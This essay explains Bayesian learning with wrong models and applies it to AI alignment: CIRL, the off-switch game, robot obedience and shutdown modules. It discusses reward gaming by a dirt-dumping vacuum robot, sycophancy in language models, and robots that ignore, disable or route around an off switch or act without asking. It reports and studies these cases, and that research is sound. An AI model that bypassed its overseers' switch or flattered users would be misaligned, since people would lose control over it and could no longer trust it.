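In the 1940s, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian learner is certain from the start that its beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, as long as its hypotheses differ in what they predict for the long run. This certainty is relative to the learner's own prior, and it is justified if that prior gives the true hypothesis some weight. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a study of economic agents with wrong models, point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the prior excludes the true distribution. The learner is still just as confident, but its confidence is unjustified because the data come from a distribution that its prior rules out.

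David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about predictions in 1962. Let P be the true probabilities of infinite sequences of observations, and Q the learner's probabilities. Suppose every event with a positive probability under P also has one under Q, a condition that Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, gives as absolute continuity of P with respect to Q. Then, with a true probability of 1, the learner's forecasts of the entire future become as close as we like to the true ones. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem for two people with different priors who watch the same data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both can be sure that their forecasts will come to agree.

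The condition is strict because it covers even events that nobody could observe in a finite time, such as heads coming up 65% of the time in the long run. A learner that spreads its prior evenly over every value from 0% to 100% gives zero probability to exactly 65%, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its forecast for the next toss still approaches 65%, which is enough for most purposes.

### Betting on the wrong coin

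Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time, but the learner still considers only 40% and 80% possible. After 65 heads in 100 tosses, its odds in favour of 80% are 2^65 ÷ 3^35, or about 737 to 1.

Somebody offers the learner a bet that costs 0.70 and returns 1 on heads. The learner expects to gain about 0.10 each time, so it accepts, but it loses 0.05 on average. Its average regret is also 0.05, because it could have declined. More experience doesn't help. After 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis are nearly 5 × 10^28 to 1, and the learner keeps betting forever. It never sees anything it had thought impossible, because a coin of either kind could produce any finite run of heads and tails.

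The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data on average. Levine explains it in terms of surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to what happened. The divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who uses the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones. For a coin that lands heads with probability p and a hypothesis that puts this probability at q, it is

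KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When p is 0.65, the divergence is about 0.127 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.061 for the 80% hypothesis. The log odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis therefore grow by about 0.066 per toss. Over 100 tosses this adds up to 6.603, and e^6.603 is about 737, as before.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner with a wrong model eventually confines its belief to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families of hypotheses and worked out how fast the belief concentrates.

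Berk also showed that the belief need not settle down if several hypotheses tie for the best fit. For example, a learner might assume that a fair coin's chance of heads is either 40% or 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 either way is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. The learner will keep switching between being almost certain of 60% and almost certain of 40%, however long the tossing continues.

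A statistician watching the 65% coin would soon suspect that both hypotheses were wrong. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives 65 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about once in 3,000 attempts, and a coin that lands heads 40% of the time gives 65 or more even less often. But Bayes's rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, so a hypothesis that fits the data poorly doesn't lose probability if its rivals fit worse. In Levine's account, too, the agent's world-model stays fixed and only its beliefs change. He calls this separation somewhat unrealistic because real agents can also revise their models.

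The learner would have stopped accepting the bet if it had given the truth even a small prior probability. Suppose it had assigned a prior probability of 0.1% to a 65% chance of heads and divided the rest equally between 40% and 80%. If 65% of tosses come up heads, it stops accepting the bet after about 115 tosses. After 200, it considers 65% about 390 times as probable as 80%.

The learner with two hypotheses is right to bet, given its beliefs. Whether its evidence supports those beliefs depends on whether the two-value assumption counts as part of the evidence. The same question arises for the rescue robot, which was built to expect miners in shaft A.

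### When actions decide what the agent sees

The learner's bets don't affect the coin, so the learner would see the same tosses even if it never bet. But in many problems, an agent observes only the results of its own actions. A shopkeeper who charges a high price learns how many people buy at that price, but gets no direct evidence of how many would buy at a lower one.

Esponda and Pouzo extend Berk's idea to such agents. Write σ(x) for the proportion of the time that the agent takes action x, and θ for one of the hypotheses it allows. The misfit of θ is

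K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) · KL(true results of x, results of x predicted by θ)

The misfit is the average divergence, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Actions that the agent never takes have zero weight, so the agent can be badly wrong about them without increasing the misfit. A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief that puts all its probability on hypotheses with the smallest misfit under σ. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, instead requires the belief to be correct.

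Their main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so its average revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. It believes sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The values that match its actual average sales are a = 42 and b = 4, which it has ruled out.

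If the monopolist always charges 10, the lines that fit its sales predict at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2. That would bring in at least 53.6 instead of 20, so it cuts the price. If it always charges 2, the only line that fits is 40 − 3 × price. This line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so it raises the price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the remaining day, and believes that sales are 40 − (10/3) × price. It then expects revenue of 66.67 from either price. It actually earns 68 when it charges 2 and 20 when it charges 10, so its average revenue is the 66.67 it expected, although it could have earned 68 every day by always charging 2.

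Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium. To prove the converse, that learners reach any given equilibrium, they have to assume that the learners are short-sighted and make small optimising mistakes that vanish over time.

A false model need not leave an agent worse off in equilibrium. In another of their examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but doesn't realise that the marginal rate, the rate on the last pound earned, rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of z is z²/400, and effort x brings in an average income of x at a cost to the worker of x²/400. The best effort is 100. A worker who thinks the tax is a fixed share of income observes the average rate and mistakes it for the marginal rate, which is twice as high. He chooses an effort of 133 and ends up 5.6 worse off. Another worker thinks the tax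 is a constant plus a fixed rate on each pound. At an effort of 100, he correctly learns that he would pay 50 pence in tax on the next pound, so he stays there and loses nothing. His model is still false, and he would badly misjudge the tax on an income of 20 or 300.

Esponda and Pouzo also analyse an instructor who praises or criticises students after each performance. Performances are random, and feedback has no effect on them. A very good performance is usually followed by a worse one, and a very bad one by a better one, because extreme results are unusual. The instructor doesn't allow for this, so she comes to believe that praise does harm and criticism helps. Calling a good performance bad, or a bad one good, damages her reputation in proportion to how far the performance was from average. With this penalty set at one particular level, she praises only the best 16% of performances. If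 lying did not damage her reputation, she would only criticise.

### Locked in, or never settling

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a widely used learning rule. At each step the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, with the probability it currently gives to that hypothesis, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The agent therefore experiments with different actions while it is unsure. The rule works well when one of the hypotheses is true.

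They consider an agent with two wrong hypotheses that recommend different actions. If each hypothesis fits better than its rival when the agent follows its recommendation, the agent becomes certain of one of them, and early luck determines which. If each fits worse when the agent follows it, the agent never settles. (In the remaining case, one hypothesis fits better whatever the agent does, and it wins.)

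Their application is a seller who learns how strong demand is but has a fixed, mistaken idea of how sensitive buyers are to price. The following figures fit their formulas:

| Seller's mistake | Price | True sales | Sales if demand is high, by the seller's model | Sales if demand is low, by the seller's model | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates sensitivity | 6 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 54 |
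| Overestimates sensitivity | 4 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Underestimates sensitivity | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Underestimates sensitivity | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 28 |

Each seller charges 6 if it believes demand is high and 4 if it believes demand is low. When the seller who overestimates sensitivity charges 6, it sells 9, which is closer to the 12 it would expect under high demand. When it charges 4, it sells 11, which is closer to the 8 it would expect under low demand. It may therefore charge 4 forever and lose 10 per period. For the seller who underestimates sensitivity, charging 6 makes demand look low and charging 4 makes it look high. It therefore keeps switching, charges each price half the time, and earns 23 on average when it could earn 28.

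Berk–Nash equilibrium describes only behaviour that has settled down, so it does not cover this endless switching. Dai and colleagues note that the same mistake about sensitivity leads to a stable outcome if the seller considers a continuous range of demand levels and always takes the action that looks best. They also find that, under mild assumptions, switching among all of an agent's hypotheses becomes harder to sustain as the number of hypotheses grows.

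*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The imagined system either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects them, and people then approve of the answer or don't. The system assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. In reality, both rates can be high. Suppose people approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones. A system that always agrees gets 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. It would come to favor honesty only if more than a quarter of its answers were honest. If both rates are below 50%, whichever response the system is giving looks worse than the other, so it alternates between them.

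On this model, flattery is ruled out only if people approve of honest answers more than half the time and of sycophantic ones less than half the time. Making honesty more rewarding than flattery isn't enough. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six families of language models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, fit the model's predictions. This doesn't establish that language models tie the two approval rates together in this way, because they could behave as predicted for other reasons. The paper's comparison is also generous, because the system without the false assumption already knows both approval rates. A system that let the two rates vary independently but had never tried honesty might still underestimate how often people approve of it, and never find out.

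### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

A learner might try to avoid this problem by excluding no possibilities. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. No real machine could run it, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs. At each step, AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. It then chooses its next action to maximise the expected total of future rewards, giving less weight to later ones.

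AIXI's prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. For pure prediction this choice matters little, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no similar bound holds for an agent that acts.

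Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior from an ordinary one for any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any small number ε. They add a large weight on another environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, this environment gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε at 0.01, the agent following π always assigns a probability of about 99% to the environment that contains hell.

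Suppose that following π has an expected value of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, even assuming that the agent gets the maximum reward forever if the threat is empty, so the agent follows π. In general, it follows π whenever π's expected future reward under the ordinary prior exceeds ε, and departs only when it has little to lose.

The agent's prior gives the true environment positive weight, as Doob's theorem requires, but the agent never performs the action that would distinguish the true environment from the false one. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, and its false belief is only about actions it never takes.

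If the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and π gets one bit in three right, the agent will also be right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. On a row of slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something, even if another pays more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to cases where the ordinary prior's combined prediction is not itself one of the environments the agent considers.

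There are exceptions. A threat of eternal punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, and AIXI learns to predict sequences if it looks only one step ahead. Bayesian agents also do well in the long run if they consider only environments in which every situation can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent, and look further ahead over time.

The theorem establishes only that some priors have this effect, and the dogmatic prior is obviously contrived. But it is hard to state a rule that excludes it. One could require that the machine behind the prior be able to imitate an ordinary machine with only a short extra program. The dogmatic machine would satisfy this rule, since with ε at 0.01 it needs just 7 extra bits. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone would first have to choose the ordinary machine.

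These results remove most of the reasons for calling AIXI optimal. One reason was its score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure and the agent use the same prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another prior, and there is a prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Another reason was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there is some computable environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

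They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior. Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. It can help AIXI, although it failed the two sellers, because AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment and theirs did not. But exploration can be dangerous. One exploring variant, BayesExp, approaches the best possible average result in every computable environment, but to do so it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to greatly reduce its reward. An agent can even meet this standard by walking into a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference, because the standard compares it with the best policy from its current position.

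### R-MAX: optimism about the unknown

Leike and Hutter mention optimism as another remedy. R-MAX, a learning algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, is a well-known example. Until it has tried an action in a given state a set number of times, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward forever, and it plans as if this were true. After that, it replaces the assumption with what it observed.

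Nearly all of R-MAX's initial assumptions are false, but they lead it to test them. If its current plan avoids everything unknown, the plan must be close to the best one available, because the agent chose it over alternatives that it overrated. If the plan includes something unknown, the agent soon tries it and learns. This can happen only a finite number of times, because there are finitely many states and actions.

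Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on average, and an agent knows this. A second machine actually pays 0.7, but the agent is convinced it pays 0.45, so the agent plays only the first machine and earns about 500 over 1,000 plays. An optimistic agent assumes the second machine pays 1, tries it 100 times, finds it pays about 0.7, and stays with it. The optimist earns about 700, even though its starting belief was further from the truth (off by 0.30 rather than 0.25).

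If the second machine had paid only 0.2, the optimist would have lost 30 over its 100 trials and then gone back to the first machine. Over 1,000 plays, the possible gain of 200 is much larger than this loss. With only 100 plays in total, the optimist would have no time to recover the loss. If touching the second machine were fatal, the optimist would die on the first trial. R-MAX's method therefore suits environments where the agent can survive its mistakes and has plenty of time left.

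An agent with accurate uncertainty about the second machine could do at least as well as R-MAX, by its own estimate, because it could calculate the value of the information from a few trials. R-MAX uses optimism in place of that calculation.

### When a less accurate belief earns more

False optimism helps by producing better information, but a less accurate belief can also earn more when there is nothing left to learn. The 80% hypothesis is closer than the 40% hypothesis to the coin's true 65%, whether we compare the percentages or the divergences. But a learner that believed 40% would refuse to pay 0.70 for the bet and so lose nothing. Berk's theorem implies that the learner ends up with the hypothesis that predicts best, which here is 80%, and it loses money by taking the bet.

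The two beliefs lead to different choices only when the bet costs between 0.40 and 0.80. Within that range, the learner that believes 80% takes the bet and the learner that believes 40% declines it. The bet is worth taking below 0.65, so the learner that believes 80% does better there, and the learner that believes 40% does better above 0.65. The divergence doesn't reflect which mistakes lose the most money, because it measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the tosses.

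A false belief can also benefit an agent because of how other agents respond to it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when people who learn with wrong models could persist in a society alongside others, judging them by their actual payoffs in strategic settings. Competition between two sellers shows how a wrong model might have an advantage. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the sellers' total output. If both know this, each produces 4 and earns 16.

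Now suppose the first seller wrongly believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and infers from the prices it sees that the price would be 7.5 at zero output. It produces 6. Its rival, which knows the truth, responds by cutting output to 3. The price is then 3, as the first seller's model predicts for a total of 9, so the first seller has no reason to change its mind. It earns 18, which is 2 more than it would earn if both sellers knew the truth.

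The first seller still has regret in the usual sense, because it could earn 20.25 by producing only 4.5 if its rival kept producing 3. But once the rival saw the lower output, it would produce more, and the two sellers would move back towards earning 16 each.

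## A robot that is wrong about what its user wants

The gamblers and sellers in the last section wanted money and were wrong about how to get it. A machine that works for somebody else can also be wrong about what its user wants. But it can serve its user badly without being wrong about anything, as the vacuum cleaner does when it is scored on how much dirt it collects.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner picks up 100 grams of dirt at the start of an eight-hour shift, and every half hour it dumps this load on the floor and collects it again. It correctly predicts that it will collect a total of 1,600 grams. All its beliefs are true, and by its own utility function its regret is zero. In a footnote to their first edition, Russell and Norvig warn designers that "you often get what you ask for". They add that the designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing dirt.

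The robot's "true utility" could mean its own utility function, its designer's performance measure, or what the householder wants. These can come apart in several ways:

| Robot's utility function | Designer's performance measure | What the householder wants | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt collected | dirt collected | a clean floor | the designer chose the wrong measure |
| dirt collected | clean rooms | a clean floor | the programmer put in the wrong function |
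| clean rooms | clean rooms | a quiet evening | the designer misjudged the householder |
| whatever the householder wants | the householder's satisfaction | a clean floor | the robot thinks she wants dirt collected |

Only the robot that is trying to give the householder what she wants has a false belief about utility. It might dump and collect dirt all day, just like the robot that values collecting dirt for its own sake. When she reaches for the off switch, she is an obstacle to the robot that values collecting dirt, but her action gives the other robot evidence that it misunderstood what she wants.

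### Leaving the objective open

Stuart Russell's later work recommends building machines of this second sort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The current edition of the textbook moves in the same direction. Its introduction includes a section called "Beneficial machines", and Russell and Norvig now allow that the performance measure may be unknown, because the designer isn't sure how to write it down or doesn't know who the eventual user will be.

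An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from what they do, assuming they act more or less optimally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) find two flaws in using it to align machines with people. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching its owner get her morning coffee will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, the assumption that people act optimally leaves no room for teaching, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show someone how to make it.

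"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. Both players know the prior probabilities of the possible values of θ, but only the human knows the actual value. Both see the state and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward.

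The robot's objective therefore never changes. What it learns about θ changes only its beliefs, and it ranks its actions by

Σ_θ Q(θ) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The robot still follows the expected-utility rule, with the human's preferences, θ, as part of the unknown state. A robot that is wrong about θ has an ordinary false belief, and we can measure its regret in the usual way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe θ, and that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ from the past. The reduced problem is still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relax the assumption that the human is rational.

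Their standard example involves office supplies. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Slides by Russell that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published take θ to be 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51:

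| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| one of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

If she makes two staples, the robot correctly infers that she prefers staples, but it can't tell how slight her preference is. By making one of each, she gives up two cents and gains $4.10 from the robot's better-informed choice. A robot that assumed she was working only for herself would conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5. The robot would be wrong, but it would still make 50 of each, so its error would cost her nothing.

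A mistaken assumption about how she behaves can also do harm. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). Suppose the robot expects this, but θ is 0.46 and she doesn't know she is supposed to be teaching. She makes two staples. The robot wrongly concludes that θ is below 0.446 and makes 90 staples, worth $48.60 to her, instead of a mixture worth $50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow an agreed strategy, and leave coordination to later work.

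A robot that assumes its user acts alone may also fail to learn her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if her action would be optimal under either of two goals, observing it can leave the robot unsure which goal she has, however rational she is. For example, the action might be the only best one under the first goal but one of two equally good ones under the second. If she chooses between equally good actions at random, a robot that started with even odds would give the first goal a probability of only two thirds after seeing her take the shared action.

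### The off-switch game

Asking people what they want is often a better way to find out than watching them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action worth U to its user. The robot aims to maximise her utility but doesn't know U, and being off is worth 0. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

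Suppose that U is +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1, and that the robot has these probabilities right. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If she always decides correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she stops some good actions and lets some bad ones through, and waiting is worth

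9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 as long as e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user never errs, the robot expects to do at least as well by waiting for her decision as by not waiting. It expects to do strictly better if it gives some probability both to helping her and to harming her. They compare this gain with the value of free information, since the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive.

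The result depends on her having a reason for what she does. If something like lightning pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5. And if the robot had no way to learn more about U, it would act just as if it were certain that the action was worth 7.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with a user who allows the action with probability

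1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β at 5, she allows 88% of the good actions in the example and only 2% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth about 7.9. With β at 10, she allows 73% and 12%, waiting is worth about 6.3, and the robot acts without her. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's own best guess)

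The incentive is strongest when the robot is unsure and the user's decisions depend closely on how good the action is. The bell curves and the pattern of mistakes assumed here are convenient rather than realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that its choice depends on only five statistics.

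### Too sure to ask

Suppose the robot underestimates the chance of harm and assigns probability p to a utility of −20. By its estimate, the expected utility of waiting exceeds that of acting by 20p − (10 + 10p)e.

| Robot's probability of harm | Expected utility of acting | Gain from asking a faultless user | Highest error rate at which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
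| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is falsely certain of +10 expects to gain nothing by asking. It acts if asking reduces the payoff even slightly, or if she might refuse by mistake. If it acts when asking is free and she never makes a mistake, its regret is 2, because it gets 7 on average when it could have had 9. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on feedback being free.

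A robot with an inaccurate belief will still ask if it has enough doubt, just as the vacuum robot would check room B if it put the chance of dirt there above 20%. Underestimating the user's judgment can lead a robot to the same mistake as underestimating the harm. If it correctly puts the chance of harm at 10% but thinks the user errs 30% of the time, it values waiting at 5.7 and acts at once.

A robot can be too uncertain about what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who give a robot a noisy indication of what they want. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more inclined to ask but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Deference is also not always desirable. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not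 let the toddler switch it off.

They also point out a gap in their model. The user's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

### Preferences the robot cannot imagine

In those examples, the robot had the wrong probabilities but allowed for the right possibilities. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a robot leaves out the right possibilities. In the paper's model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot can obey or do something else. Her reward for an action is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as price and speed. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

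A robot with a correct model of its user does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and strictly better unless it also always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the user never makes a mistake, so a robot guaranteed to obey does less well than it could for a user who does. The advantage of disobeying is eventually largest with the least rational users, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

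Suppose a café robot knows about price and speed but not caffeine. It has three drinks: one cheap and fast, one expensive and slow, and one exactly halfway between them in price and speed. A customer orders the middle one because it is the only decaffeinated drink. Whatever weights the robot gives to price and speed, one of the other two drinks scores higher than the middle one, unless all three tie. The robot infers that she made a mistake and serves her something else. Repeating the order won't help, because no number of orders will lead the robot to a hypothesis that its prior leaves out.

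Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions at each step. Robots that were missing some relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but they still outperformed the obedient robot and eventually learned the right weights. This suggests giving a robot too many features rather than too few, although its designer may still leave out a relevant one, such as caffeine.

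The robot can also be wrong about how often its user makes mistakes. A cruder method handles this error more safely than a fully Bayesian one. It uses no prior and picks the weights under which her orders are most probable. A wrong error rate multiplies all these weights by the same factor, so the same action still looks best. A fully Bayesian robot combines her orders with its prior, and a wrong error rate makes it rely too much or too little on the orders.

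The cruder method also offers a way to detect missing features. If its model is good enough, a robot using this method should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best one. The researchers had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. If it often would not have, it kept obeying after the tenth. In the simulations, this recovered much of what robots with missing features lost, without making robots with complete models do worse.

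### A sign error

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) that an off switch is meant for when something else has failed, and that the failure may be in the code that is supposed to make the robot defer. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One route through the game is worth 2 − 52θ to the user, so 2 or −50, and another is worth 1 whatever θ is. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

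The faulty robot thinks the risky route is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that route whatever it believes about θ and whatever its user orders. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Her average is therefore at most −0.6 whatever strategy she uses, so the game is not worth playing.

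Carey then adds an off switch and tries a series of repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | What she can achieve on average |
|---|---|---|
| the robot decides whether to obey the switch | ignores it | less than 0 |
| hard-wired obedience to the switch | shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| the same, but there is a way round the switch | goes round it | less than 0 |
| the same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as a sound robot also does | 0 |
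| the same, with a reward for shutting down equal to what it would otherwise expect | obeys if going round costs it a little, goes round if that pays a little | more than 0 or less than 0 |

We can describe the faulty robot in two ways. If its utility function is the formula in its code, it has no false belief about utility and is pursuing the wrong goal, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt. If its goal is to satisfy the user, and the formula states what it believes will satisfy her, it is certain of something false. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning requires the second description, but the robot behaves the same under both. Giving a machine the objective of doing whatever the user wants turns mistakes in the objective into false beliefs, which helps only if the machine can correct them.

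Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume the robot has the right probabilities for θ, given its evidence. To be safe against every programming error, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He also doubts that checking the robot's model against the user's orders is enough. A robot's code might fail to distinguish a good action from a bad one, so that it does the bad one whenever it decides to do "the action". Each time the user orders the good action, the robot registers a successful prediction, so it passes the test perfectly and then does the bad action forever.

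Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the same framework, but his table of repairs shows how hard it is to get the incentives right, and the paper doesn't construct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named wrong models as a subject for future work, so the disagreement is mostly about how far to rely on the idealised theorems in the meantime. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

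### When the robot knows something the user doesn't

A robot may have good reason not to defer even if all its beliefs are true and its user is perfectly rational. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has a program for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern kind. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program is worth:

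| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to allow the program only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and waits only when the program is modern, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user can then infer from the assistant's waiting that the program is modern.

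If the user or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can safely decide alone. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers to the user if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of program without asking under the best plan, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

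If the assistant has the payoffs right, it bypasses the user only when this serves her better, so nothing has gone wrong. But if it doesn't know that legacy programs have started to crash version 2.0, with a payoff of, say, −20 instead of −1, its policy of running them unasked has an average payoff of (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3, and she gets no chance to stop it. Better communication is a safer remedy. If the assistant can tell her which kind of program it has, it can always leave the decision to her, and she runs only compatible programs, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues show that adding a few possible messages sometimes makes the assistant defer less when it still can't convey everything it knows.

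### Doubts about deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumption that an uncertain machine will choose to learn. Neth uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who might book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If he thinks the range is −10 to 90, the averages are 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking first.

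Because Rob gains so little by asking, a slightly unreliable connection can change whether he should ask. Suppose he mishears "yes" as "no", or "no" as "yes", with probability e. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e, so he should book without asking if he mishears more than about 1.2% of the time. This is true even if Alice is perfectly rational and Rob knows it.

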